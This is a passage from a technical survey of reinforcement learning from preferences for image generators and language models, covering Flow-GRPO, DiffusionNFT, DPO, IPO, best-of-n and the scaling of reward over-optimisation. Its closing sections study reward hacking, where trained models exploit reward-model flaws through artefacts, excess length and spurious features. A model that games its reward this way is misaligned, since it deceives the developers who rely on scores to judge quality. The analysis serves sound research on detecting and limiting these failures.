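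The other weakness of training on the reward gradient is greater exposure to flaws in the reward model. A policy gradient can exploit a flaw only after the generator has produced a picture that shows it. The reward gradient directly indicates which small pixel changes raise the score, whether or not a person would see an improvement. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (Ouyang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used the gradient of PickScore to steer a diffusion model while it generated pictures. Weak steering made little visible difference, and strong steering produced obvious artefacts. The test did not involve retraining the generator, but fine-tuning on the same gradient carries the same risk.

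McAllister and colleagues tested reward gradients on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their reward combined PickScore with a vision-language model's confidence that the picture matched the prompt, and their standard set-up generated 864 pictures per epoch. In one variant, they computed the gradient for the finished picture and adjusted every denoising step in that direction. After 200 epochs, the model scored 81.5 for prompt alignment on OneIG-Bench, an independent test. In another variant, they also backpropagated the gradient through the sampler, and the model scored only 66.7. The lower score evidently came from backpropagating through the sampler rather than from the reward gradient itself. The second variant was not a tuned version of ReFL or DRaFT, so its result is weak evidence against either method.

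### Adding noise to a flow model

DDPO and DPOK need a random sampler, but flow models normally use a deterministic one, where the only randomness is in the starting noise. Each step has one possible outcome, so there is no $\log\pi$ to differentiate, and the sampler can't take a different step from the same point. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) describes this as a conflict between efficient sampling and the exploration that reinforcement learning requires.

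*Flow-GRPO* (2025) resolves it by adding noise at each step and correcting for it. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gives the update, which in this notation is

$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\left[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat\epsilon\right]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon,\qquad \hat\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 down to 0, so $\Delta t$ is negative. The symbol $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\hat\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the picture. The amount of fresh noise is set by $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where developers choose $a$. The extra term in the bracket removes some of the old noise to compensate for the fresh noise.

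A one-pixel picture shows how the correction balances the fresh noise. Suppose the pixel's value in real pictures and the starting noise both follow a standard normal distribution. Halfway through, at $t=0.5$, the pixel has a variance of 0.5, the velocity is zero and $\hat\epsilon$ equals $x_t$. With $\sigma_t=0.7$ and a step of 0.1, the correction shrinks the pixel by 4.9%, which lowers the variance to 0.452. The fresh noise then adds 0.049, bringing the variance back to 0.501. Without the correction, the variance would have grown to 0.549, and repeated steps would have left the picture too noisy.

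*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) explains that the correction comes from the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how a distribution changes under random motion. If the network is accurate and the steps are very short, the noisy sampler produces the same distribution of pictures as the deterministic one at every noise level. Developers can therefore train with noise and switch it off afterwards.

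Each step is again a normal distribution, so the formula from DDPO applies. Flow-GRPO calculates the advantage as GRPO does, by comparing the scores of several pictures for one prompt, and gives every denoising step of a picture the same advantage. DanceGRPO, another method from 2025, does much the same.

As with text, dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify gaps that are only noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the division within each group with

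$$A_i=\mathrm{sign}(d_i)\,|d_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

where $d_i$ is the score minus the group mean, and then rescales across the whole batch. With $\gamma=1$, gaps ten times as wide count a hundred times as much. On the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1 Dev, this version reached 0.67 on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, compared with 0.54 for DanceGRPO. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the difference was only 0.53 to 0.51.

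McAllister and colleagues reran Flow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward. After 1,000 epochs, the score reached 23.43, close to the result in the original paper. The run generated about 864,000 pictures in 40 steps each, which took roughly 35 million network evaluations for sampling alone. With their combined reward, the style of the pictures drifted, and grid-like artefacts appeared and disappeared late in training.

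The sampler caused part of the trouble. With steps of a realistic length, it sometimes adds too much noise, so the noise level in the image no longer quite matches the one the network was trained on for that step. McAllister and colleagues wrote a sampler that first denoises slightly too far and then adds noise to return to the right level. This change alone raised the OneIG-Bench alignment score after 200 epochs from 71.1 to 76.7.

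### Training on the noising process

*DiffusionNFT* (2025) avoids step probabilities by reusing the method that trains flow models in pretraining, where the network sees a picture $x_0$ mixed with noise $x_1$ and learns to predict the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$. DiffusionNFT applies this to the generator's own pictures and uses each picture's score to decide whether to train the generator towards or away from it.

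The score $r$ must first lie between 0 and 1. Write $v_{\text{old}}$ for the prediction of the model that generated the pictures and $v_\theta$ for that of the model in training. As *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) sets out, the method builds two blends of them:

$$v^+=(1-\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}+\beta\,v_\theta,\qquad v^-=(1+\beta)\,v_{\text{old}}-\beta\,v_\theta$$

The first moves from the old prediction towards the new one, and the second moves the same distance the opposite way. The loss is

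$$L=\mathbb E\Big[r\,\|v^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v^--v\|^2\Big]$$

If $r$ is 1, only the first term remains, and $v_\theta$ learns to reproduce the picture. If $r$ is 0, the second term pushes $v_\theta$ away from it. If $r$ is 0.5, the two effects cancel.

Expanding the squares shows what the model learns overall. If the old prediction was already the average of the possible targets, the loss is smallest at

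$$v_\theta=v_{\text{old}}+\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[r\,(v-v_{\text{old}})\,\big|\,x_t\big]$$

For example, suppose a noisy picture could have come from either of two finished pictures, with target velocities of 1.0 and 0.6 and scores of 0.9 and 0.3. The old prediction is 0.8. With $\beta=1$, the new prediction is 0.92, which is closer to the velocity of the better picture. If both pictures had scored 0.9, the prediction would have stayed at 0.8, so the loss has a baseline built in. A smaller $\beta$ makes the change larger, though this $\beta$ is not the coefficient of a KL penalty.

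This loss does not depend on how the sampler reached the picture, so developers can use any sampler, including a deterministic one, and need to keep only the finished pictures and their scores. Unlike the weighted training of Lee and colleagues, the method also learns from bad pictures.

*DiffusionNFT* reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO. This is a best-case figure, but some gain is plausible because the method adds no noise along the path that would need to be averaged away. McAllister and colleagues caution that on-policy methods using the ordinary denoising loss rely on strong regularisation to stay stable when training image generators. *MeanFlowNFT* adapts the approach to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer time interval.

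### Pairs that share the same noise

Several methods from 2026 try to make each comparison more informative. Two pictures generated from different starting noise differ in almost everything, so it is hard to attribute a gap in their scores to any particular difference. McAllister and colleagues generate two pictures from the same starting noise, with slight randomness along the way, so they mostly share a layout and differ in details. They subtract the worse picture from the better one and shift every denoising step in that direction, in proportion to the gap in scores.

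With the combined reward, this method scored 82.1 for alignment after 200 epochs, against 71.1 for Flow-GRPO, and peaked at 84.3 against 79.6. About half of the gain at 200 epochs came from the better sampler. The method reached a fixed target reward in 19 times less GPU time than Flow-GRPO when both used 40 sampling steps, and in 5 times less than a faster configuration of Flow-GRPO that used 10 steps. For the same gain in reward, the variety of images fell about as much as with Flow-GRPO.

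Because the method needs only one preference per pair, it can work without a reward model. In a small trial, one of the researchers compared 3,200 pairs of newly generated images over about four hours while the model trained on the choices. The trial shows that live human feedback is feasible, but the published evidence is only a few sequences of images, which is too little to judge how well it works.

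*Routing Policy Optimization for Online Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sampler deterministic and puts the randomness inside the network. At a few sampling steps, each block of the picture can draw information from only a random selection of the other blocks. Training compares two pictures that differ only in these selections and moves the ordinary network towards the better one. With HPSv3 as the reward, 50 training steps raised the validation score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from about 3.9 to 9.9, while Flow-GRPO raised it to 8.8. Each result comes from a single run. On a video model, the method used 24 H100 GPU-hours and Flow-GRPO used 75, though Shen and colleagues did not match the runs for compute.

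### Does every denoising step need training?

*Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that denoising steps are not all equally useful for training. In the early steps, the image is mostly noise and only weakly linked to the final score. In the last steps, little remains to change, and further training tends to overfit small details that the reward model scores highly.

Their add-on, AdaScope, chooses which steps to train for each prompt. At every step, it estimates the finished picture. Training starts once the estimate's match to the prompt, measured by CLIP, begins to change steadily, and stops once the estimated reward levels off. On average, it trained from about step 5 to step 32.

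| Method, on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Hours to a PickScore of 22 | With AdaScope | Hours to an aesthetic score of 7 | With AdaScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | 13.2 | 5.4 | 12.3 | 5.2 |
| DPOK | 14.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 7.0 |

These times are for eight H20 GPUs. Pictures were also more varied at the same score. Training a fixed window from step 5 to step 32 took slightly less time per batch than AdaScope, so the saving per batch comes from skipping steps rather than choosing them adaptively. Yan and colleagues found that the adaptive choice earned more reward, however. The gains were smaller on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

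Other work also leaves out the late steps but uses early ones. Shen and colleagues add randomness only at early steps, where it can still change the result. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), which trains a flow model for speech, limits both noise and training to a window of early steps. The case for skipping late steps is therefore stronger than the case for skipping early ones. However, McAllister and colleagues got good results by training every step, so the problem may lie partly in giving random deviations equal credit.

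### Guidance during rollouts

Most image generators use classifier-free guidance to follow prompts more closely. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde v=v_\theta(x_t\mid\text{no prompt})+w\,\big[v_\theta(x_t\mid c)-v_\theta(x_t\mid\text{no prompt})\big]$$

A weight $w$ of 1 means no guidance. If the network predicts 0.6 for a pixel with the prompt and 0.5 without it, a weight of 5 gives 1.0. Guidance usually makes pictures sharper and more faithful to the prompt, but less varied, and it doubles the number of network evaluations.

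Developers have to decide whether to use classifier-free guidance when generating rollouts, when computing the loss, or both. Black and colleagues generated images with a guidance weight of 5. When they trained only the prediction made with the prompt, performance deteriorated quickly after the first round, probably because each update changed the prediction that the fixed weight was exaggerating. Training the guided prediction itself solved the problem. They showed this with reward-weighted training, and also used guidance for both the rollouts and the loss in DDPO.

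Qwen-Image-2.0's developers used guidance only when generating rollouts. This gives the reward model better pictures to score, but it creates a mismatch for a policy gradient because the pictures come from a different distribution than the one being trained.

Recent work often uses no guidance. McAllister and colleagues compared guidance weights of 1, 2 and 4.5, each in both places. Guidance made a large difference to quality before training, but the gap narrowed as training went on. After training, guidance mainly reduced variety and gave pictures a high-contrast look. *DiffusionNFT* reports that its tuned model beats guided baselines on a range of rewards. Shen and colleagues used no guidance for images but a weight of 5 for video.

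Training without guidance is therefore a sensible first choice for a current image model, and it reduces the compute needed for both rollouts and later use. Guidance is worth the extra compute if the untrained model's pictures are so poor without it that the reward model's scores don't separate good from bad. In that case, using guidance for both rollouts and later use is safer than using it only for rollouts.

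### Choosing a route

None of these papers tests every route under the same conditions, so the choice depends mostly on the reward and the available memory.

| Route | What the reward must provide | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising steps as actions (DDPO, DPOK) | A score for the finished picture | Many rollouts, and training at every step | Slow, noisy learning and changes of style |
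| Reward gradient (ReFL, DRaFT) | A gradient for every pixel | Memory for each step it passes through | Artefacts that the reward model scores highly |
| Flow model with added noise (Flow-GRPO) | Scores that clearly separate pictures for the same prompt | Groups of rollouts, and training at many steps | Style drift, grid-like artefacts and inflated tiny gaps |
| Noising process (DiffusionNFT) | A score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | Fresh rollouts, but no stored paths | Instability if regularisation is weak |
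| Pairs from shared noise (McAllister and colleagues) | A score, or one preference per pair | Two full rollouts per prompt | Less varied pictures |

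## Training without a reward model or without reinforcement learning

Full RLHF requires training a reward model, training the generator, and sampling rollouts throughout the generator's training. Several simpler methods skip at least one of these steps. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the generator on preference pairs, without a reward model or rollouts. Best-of-n sampling keeps the reward model but doesn't train the generator. Both are much easier to run than full RLHF, and there is now fairly good evidence about their drawbacks.

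### DPO

Solving the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels when this formula goes into the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

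Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put the generator in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and fitted it to preference pairs by maximum likelihood. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

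This is the usual reward model loss, with $\beta$ times a log-ratio as the score. Training requires only two models in memory, the generator and the reference model, while PPO requires four.

For example, take $\beta=0.1$ and these invented probabilities:

| | Preferred reply | Other reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Generator A | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.63 |
| Generator B | 0.002 | 0.00125 | 0.63 |

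Generator A has doubled the first probability and halved the second. The log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.69, their difference is 1.39, and multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.139. The logistic function turns that into a 53.5% chance of the observed choice, so the loss is 0.63.

The gradient raises the preferred reply's log-probability and lowers the other's, weighted by the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, here 46.5%. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weight could make the model degenerate. They recommend sampling pairs from the reference model. To reduce the mismatch when pairs come from an unknown model, they first fine-tune the reference model on the preferred replies.

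### When both probabilities fall

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so generator B in the table has the same loss as generator A, even though it produces the preferred reply one-tenth as often as the reference model does. Lowering the preferred reply's log-probability by 1 and the other's by 2 reduces the loss as much as raising the preferred reply's by 1 and leaving the other unchanged. Training can easily lower both log-probabilities because the same weights produce both replies, which often share many words.

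The two replies together have a probability of 7% under the reference model and 0.3% under generator B. The other 6.7 percentage points have moved to replies that nobody compared, and nothing in the loss steers them toward good ones. With rollouts, the generator would produce some of those replies during training and the reward model would score them. DPO lacks this check, so it needs data with wider coverage.

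Developers can detect the problem by logging the two log-probabilities separately, not just their difference. Adding an SFT term for the preferred reply directly counteracts the fall.

### What IPO changes

DPO has another problem when labels are unanimous. If 73% of people choose the first reply and $\beta$ is 0.1, training stops widening the gap between the log-ratios at about 10. If every label favours the first reply, no finite gap minimizes the loss. This is common because most pairs have only one label.

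Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in response. As *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains, they argued that DPO overfits near-deterministic preferences and in effect ignores the KL penalty. IPO instead aims for a fixed gap:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

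Here $\tau$ plays the same role as $\beta$. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so training should raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other by a factor of about 148, and no more. If a share $p$ of labels favours one reply, the loss is smallest at a gap of $(p-\tfrac12)/\tau$, which is 2.3 for a 73% majority.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) puts DPO and IPO in one framework. Both maximise a function of the probability that one response is preferred to another, minus a KL penalty. For DPO and standard RLHF, the function is the log-odds, which can be infinite. For IPO, it is the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. IPO therefore does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption, and *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) notes that the online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD.

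Both probabilities can still fall under IPO, because it too constrains only their ratio. The fixed target can also be too small to reverse the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that if the reference model gives the worse reply a high enough probability relative to the better one (more than 148 times as high in this example), the worse reply remains more probable even after a perfect fit.

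### Diffusion-DPO and a 2026 successor

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses denoising errors in place of the finished picture's probability. Training adds random noise $\epsilon$ to both pictures in a pair, and the trained and reference networks each predict that noise. For each picture, the method computes how much larger the trained network's error is:

$$s(x)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,c)\|^2,\qquad L=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[s(x_w)-s(x_l)]\big)$$

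Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture and $c$ the prompt. A lower error roughly corresponds to a higher probability. Suppose the trained network's error is 0.0005 lower than the reference network's on the preferred picture and 0.0002 higher on the rejected picture. With $\beta=2000$, the argument of the logistic function is 1.4 and the loss is 0.22. The large $\beta$ compensates for the tiny differences in error. As with text, the loss can fall while the network gets worse on both pictures, as long as it gets worse faster on the rejected one.

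In *CRAFT*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) trained this way on about 851,000 pairs. Its average score from HPSv2.1, a reward model, was 29.8, compared with 27.9 for the original. The ImageReward score rose from 0.82 to 1.04. Both scores are predictions of human preferences rather than human judgements, and SDXL is now an old model.

*Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved Diffusion-DPO for flow models. Diffusion-DPO adds noise unrelated to the noise that the picture was generated from. The paper's method, PNAPO, instead stores the original starting noise with each picture. Flow models follow a nearly straight path from noise to picture, so mixing the two gives a good estimate of the intermediate images. PNAPO also adjusts $\beta$ according to the reward gap and the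 stage of training.

| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | HPSv2.1 | Training, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 30.50 | – |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.66 | 30.84 | 422 |
| PNAPO | 0.69 | 31.71 | 35 |

HPSv2.1 also labelled PNAPO's training pairs, so the GenEval result is the more independent evidence. PNAPO saves a lot of compute, but the evidence that people prefer its images is weak. In a study with ten participants, it got 56% of the votes for overall preference, which could be due to chance. IPO scored about the same as Diffusion-DPO in these tests.

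PNAPO trains without a reward model but uses one to label its preference pairs. DPO-style training avoids reward models entirely only when people label the pairs.

### Best-of-n and fine-tuning on the best samples

Best-of-n sampling returns the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. If each output succeeds with probability $p$ and the scorer always scores a success above a failure, the chance of returning a success is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p=20\%$, that is 59% for four outputs and 97% for sixteen. The results stay fairly close to the original distribution, because their KL divergence from it is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The bound is 1.8 for $n=16$ and 3.9 for $n=128$.

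The drawback is that the model must generate $n$ outputs for every request. Fine-tuning on the best samples, also called rejection sampling, moves this extra generation into training. Developers generate many outputs, keep those that score highest and train the model to imitate them.

Training a model to imitate the preferred responses in an existing preference dataset is not an adequate substitute. Rafailov and colleagues found that this barely improved an SFT model's summaries, probably because the preferred summary in a pair is often still ordinary.

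Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite 10,000 prompts in several ways and generated pictures from both the original and rewritten prompts. They filtered the pictures with three reward models and fine-tuned SDXL on the best 100. The tuned model scored 32.7 on HPSv2.1 and 1.31 on ImageReward, which was not used in the selection. Both scores are higher than Diffusion-DPO's. Fine-tuning took 4 GPU-hours, compared with 638 for Diffusion-DPO, but the 4 hours exclude the time spent generating and scoring tens of thousands of candidates.

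Choosing the top 100 pictures may matter less than it appears. In a separate test, training on 500 random pictures from the filtered set gave an HPSv2.1 score of 33.1, against 33.2 for the top 100. Some of the gain probably comes from the rewritten prompts, since training paired each picture with the original prompt, which taught the model to treat a short request as a detailed one. No people judged the results.

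Ouyang and colleagues, who found that steering with PickScore's gradient produced artefacts, propose another method that leaves the generator unchanged. They train a small extra network to predict, from a noisy image, the expected value of $e^{r/\beta}$ for the finished image. The gradient of the logarithm of this prediction steers each denoising step towards the exact solution of the penalised objective. They report results comparable to those of fine-tuned models in one-step generation, with at least 60% less computation.

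### How many samples is reinforcement learning worth?

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, November 2026) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning for images. The trained model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, fine-tuned with Flow-GRPO. Its reward for object prompts came from an object detector that checks whether a picture contains the right things, not from a model of human preference. The results therefore concern correctness and give little evidence about beauty or style.

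On 398 new prompts, two automatic judges passed 41% of the original model's pictures and 68% of the trained model's. If a perfect picker chose among the original model's pictures, 7.5 samples matched one picture from the trained model. The average hides a sharp difference between prompts:

| | Prompts without a position | Prompts with a position, such as "left of" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 319 | 79 |
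| One picture from the trained model is correct | 76% | 92% |
| A person finds a correct picture from the original model | 76%, among 3 | 52%, among 8 |

On ordinary object prompts, the trained model did about as well as the original model did when the best of about three samples was kept. On prompts that specified a position, the original could not match the trained model even when the best of 32 samples was always chosen. The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original failed in 128 attempts, though the original solved half of them when given 1,024 attempts.

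In practice, models that pick the best of several pictures make mistakes. When an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model chose among 16 pictures, people found its choice correct for 70.4% of prompts, compared with 75.9% for one picture from the trained model. A 38-billion-parameter picker narrowed the gap to 2.3 points in a second check. PickScore, a reward model for general preference, picked poorly. Automatic judges found its choice among 16 correct only 46.5% of the time, so such a reward model can miss most of the benefit of extra samples when the aim is correctness.

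Best-of-16 takes about 16 times as much computation per request as generating a single output. Bhatnagar calculates that avoiding this extra computation offsets 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. The Flow-GRPO model took roughly 2,000 GPU-hours to train, which doubles the number of prompts needed. A small project may never receive that many, but a popular service would quickly.

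### A person in place of the reward model

In their live trial, McAllister and colleagues kept the rollouts and replaced only the reward model, using one researcher's choices over 50 rounds of 64 pairs. This avoids the stale comparisons that limit DPO, and the trial used 3,200 pairs, compared with 851,000 for Diffusion-DPO. But each pair took about 4.5 seconds, including generation and training, so the 432,000 pairs in one of the team's full-length runs would take a person about 540 hours. The trial also followed only one person's taste. The method could plausibly tune a model to an art director's style, but there is no evidence yet that it could replace a reward model for a general product.

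### Does full RLHF earn its cost?

The first comparisons favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used it to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had used for training, DPO's win rate against the human-written summaries was 36% and PPO's was 26%.

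These results are weaker evidence against PPO than they seem. Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model reached 61% with human judges in 2020, which suggests that the PPO baseline may have been poor, although the two studies used different judges. For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to beat its untuned base, so they used best-of-128 sampling in place of PPO.

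Later work mostly favors training on fresh outputs over training on fixed pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites five comparisons from 2024 in which training on fresh outputs did better, including one by Xu and colleagues that compared PPO directly with DPO.

This is surprising in theory because a reward model learns from the same human labels as DPO, and sampling more text creates no new information about what people want. Swamy and colleagues proved that if the reward model and generator can represent the same set of reward functions, and training finds the exact optimum, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy.

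Their experiments still found a gap between offline and online training. To rule out differences between algorithms, they used DPO's loss for both. The offline version trained on human-labelled pairs of Reddit summaries. For the online version, the generator wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model fitted to the same human data picked the best and worst, and the generator trained on that pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across several dataset sizes. Online training also improved a generator that had already gone through DPO, without any new human labels.

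Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely helped, so more data did not explain the gap. The KL penalty did not explain it either, since it was the same in both versions.

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging an output is often simpler than producing it. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn the simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that do well by that rule, whereas DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly. Consistent with this, a separate reward model predicted held-out choices better than DPO's implicit reward did, even when both started from the same model and used the same data.

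If this explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. For two-word summaries, online training added about one point at most. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with one particular human summary. Judging by ROUGE-L requires knowing that summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it.

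This is good evidence for combining a reward model with fresh outputs. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker, because all the tests involved summarisation, and two-word summaries may leave little room for any method to improve. The study did not use PPO, so it gives no reason to prefer a policy gradient to online DPO.

### When to use each method

DPO is a sensible first choice for a team with a fixed set of good comparisons and little compute, especially if the compared outputs resemble those of its own model. IPO is worth trying if the labels are nearly all one-sided and the gap between the log-ratios keeps growing. For flow-based image generators, a team that creates its own pairs should store the starting noise, which takes almost no extra effort.

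If a trustworthy reward model is available, online DPO gives much of the benefit of training on fresh outputs without a value model or a policy gradient. Best-of-n suits products with few requests, but it works only if the generator already produces good outputs fairly often and the selection method can identify them. As requests increase, fine-tuning on the selected outputs is the natural next step. Direct human choices suit short runs with a narrow aim, where one person can judge the outputs at a glance.

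Full RLHF is worth the effort when many people will use the model, good outputs are rare but do occur, and recognising them is much easier than producing them. It also requires people who can keep the reward model up to date and notice when training goes wrong. A team without such people will probably get a better model from DPO.

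## When the score rises and quality falls

Every reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others. Training favours outputs that score highly, so the overrated ones become more common. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while quality, as judged by people, levels off and then falls. This is called over-optimisation, and reward hacking is one form of it.

### How training finds the mistakes

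*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature. If only the third output has that feature (an invented value of 1, against 0 for the others), the numbers are:

| | Probability before training | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
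| Output 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Output 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On pairs of different outputs sampled from the untrained generator, this reward picks the better one 92% of the time, because the third output rarely appears. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective shows what happens as the penalty weakens:

| | KL divergence | Probability of output 3 | Average reward | Average quality |
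|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| $\beta=0.1$ | 0.32 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| $\beta=0.05$ | 0.81 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| $\beta=0.02$ | 3.05 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, quality improves because output 1 replaces output 2. Once output 2 is nearly gone, the generator can raise the reward further only by producing more of the worst output.

Random noise in the scores would not normally make quality fall as the score rises. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if the score is the sum of quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, quality rises on average half as much as the score.

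Quality can fall as the score rises only if the reward model's errors get worse at higher scores. Such errors become more common as the generator's outputs move away from the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the comparisons, so the reward model learns to give them higher scores. The generator then writes answers longer than any the labellers saw, and at those lengths longer is no longer always better. Gao and colleagues had seen trained models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

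*Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses reward errors in different parts of the quality range. When the errors are among the best outputs, the win rate can look acceptable at a small KL divergence and then collapse as the divergence grows. An overall accuracy figure can easily hide such errors because top outputs are rare in most test sets.

### The measured curves

Tracking quality throughout training would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the true measure of quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. Finally, they optimised a generator against each smaller model and scored the generator's replies with the large one.

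Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial generator. The large model's score, which represents true quality, followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the weight of a KL penalty. Quality rises faster when $\alpha$ is larger and starts to fall sooner when $\beta$ is larger. Setting the derivative to zero shows that quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning.

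Take invented coefficients of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$ for best-of-n, and $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.2$ for reinforcement learning:

| KL divergence | $d$ | Quality, best-of-n | Quality, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 55 | 7.4 | – | 1.48 (peak) |
| 225 | 15 | – | 0.88 |

Best-of-n gives the best replies with about 147 samples per prompt. A developer who took 22,000 samples, which corresponds to a divergence of 9, would do 150 times the work and get worse replies.

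The sample numbers match the pattern in the experiments, where replies improved and then worsened at much higher divergence with reinforcement learning. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same reward-model score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Quality peaked higher with larger reward models. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. A 6-billion-parameter generator started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost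 the same divergence.

Results on single prompts are much noisier than the averages. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 replies, a tornado from 100, and a pothole from 30,000. The large reward model, which the experiment treats as the true judge, also wrongly preferred the pothole, scoring it 0.55 against 0.48 for the sponge. The experiment measures only how far a small reward model departs from a large one, so it misses the large one's own errors about what people want.

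### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already noticed that the reward model's score rose during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in score took about four times the divergence. Their explanation is that a small change to the generator shifts the score in proportion to the size of the change, but shifts the divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

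This pattern describes the reward model's score, not the quality of the replies. To estimate the gap between score and quality, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained generators against one reward model and scored the replies with both. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the reward model not used in training gave lower scores. The scores diverged less when the reward models were larger. This method probably underestimates the problem, because two models trained on the same kind of data can make the same mistakes.

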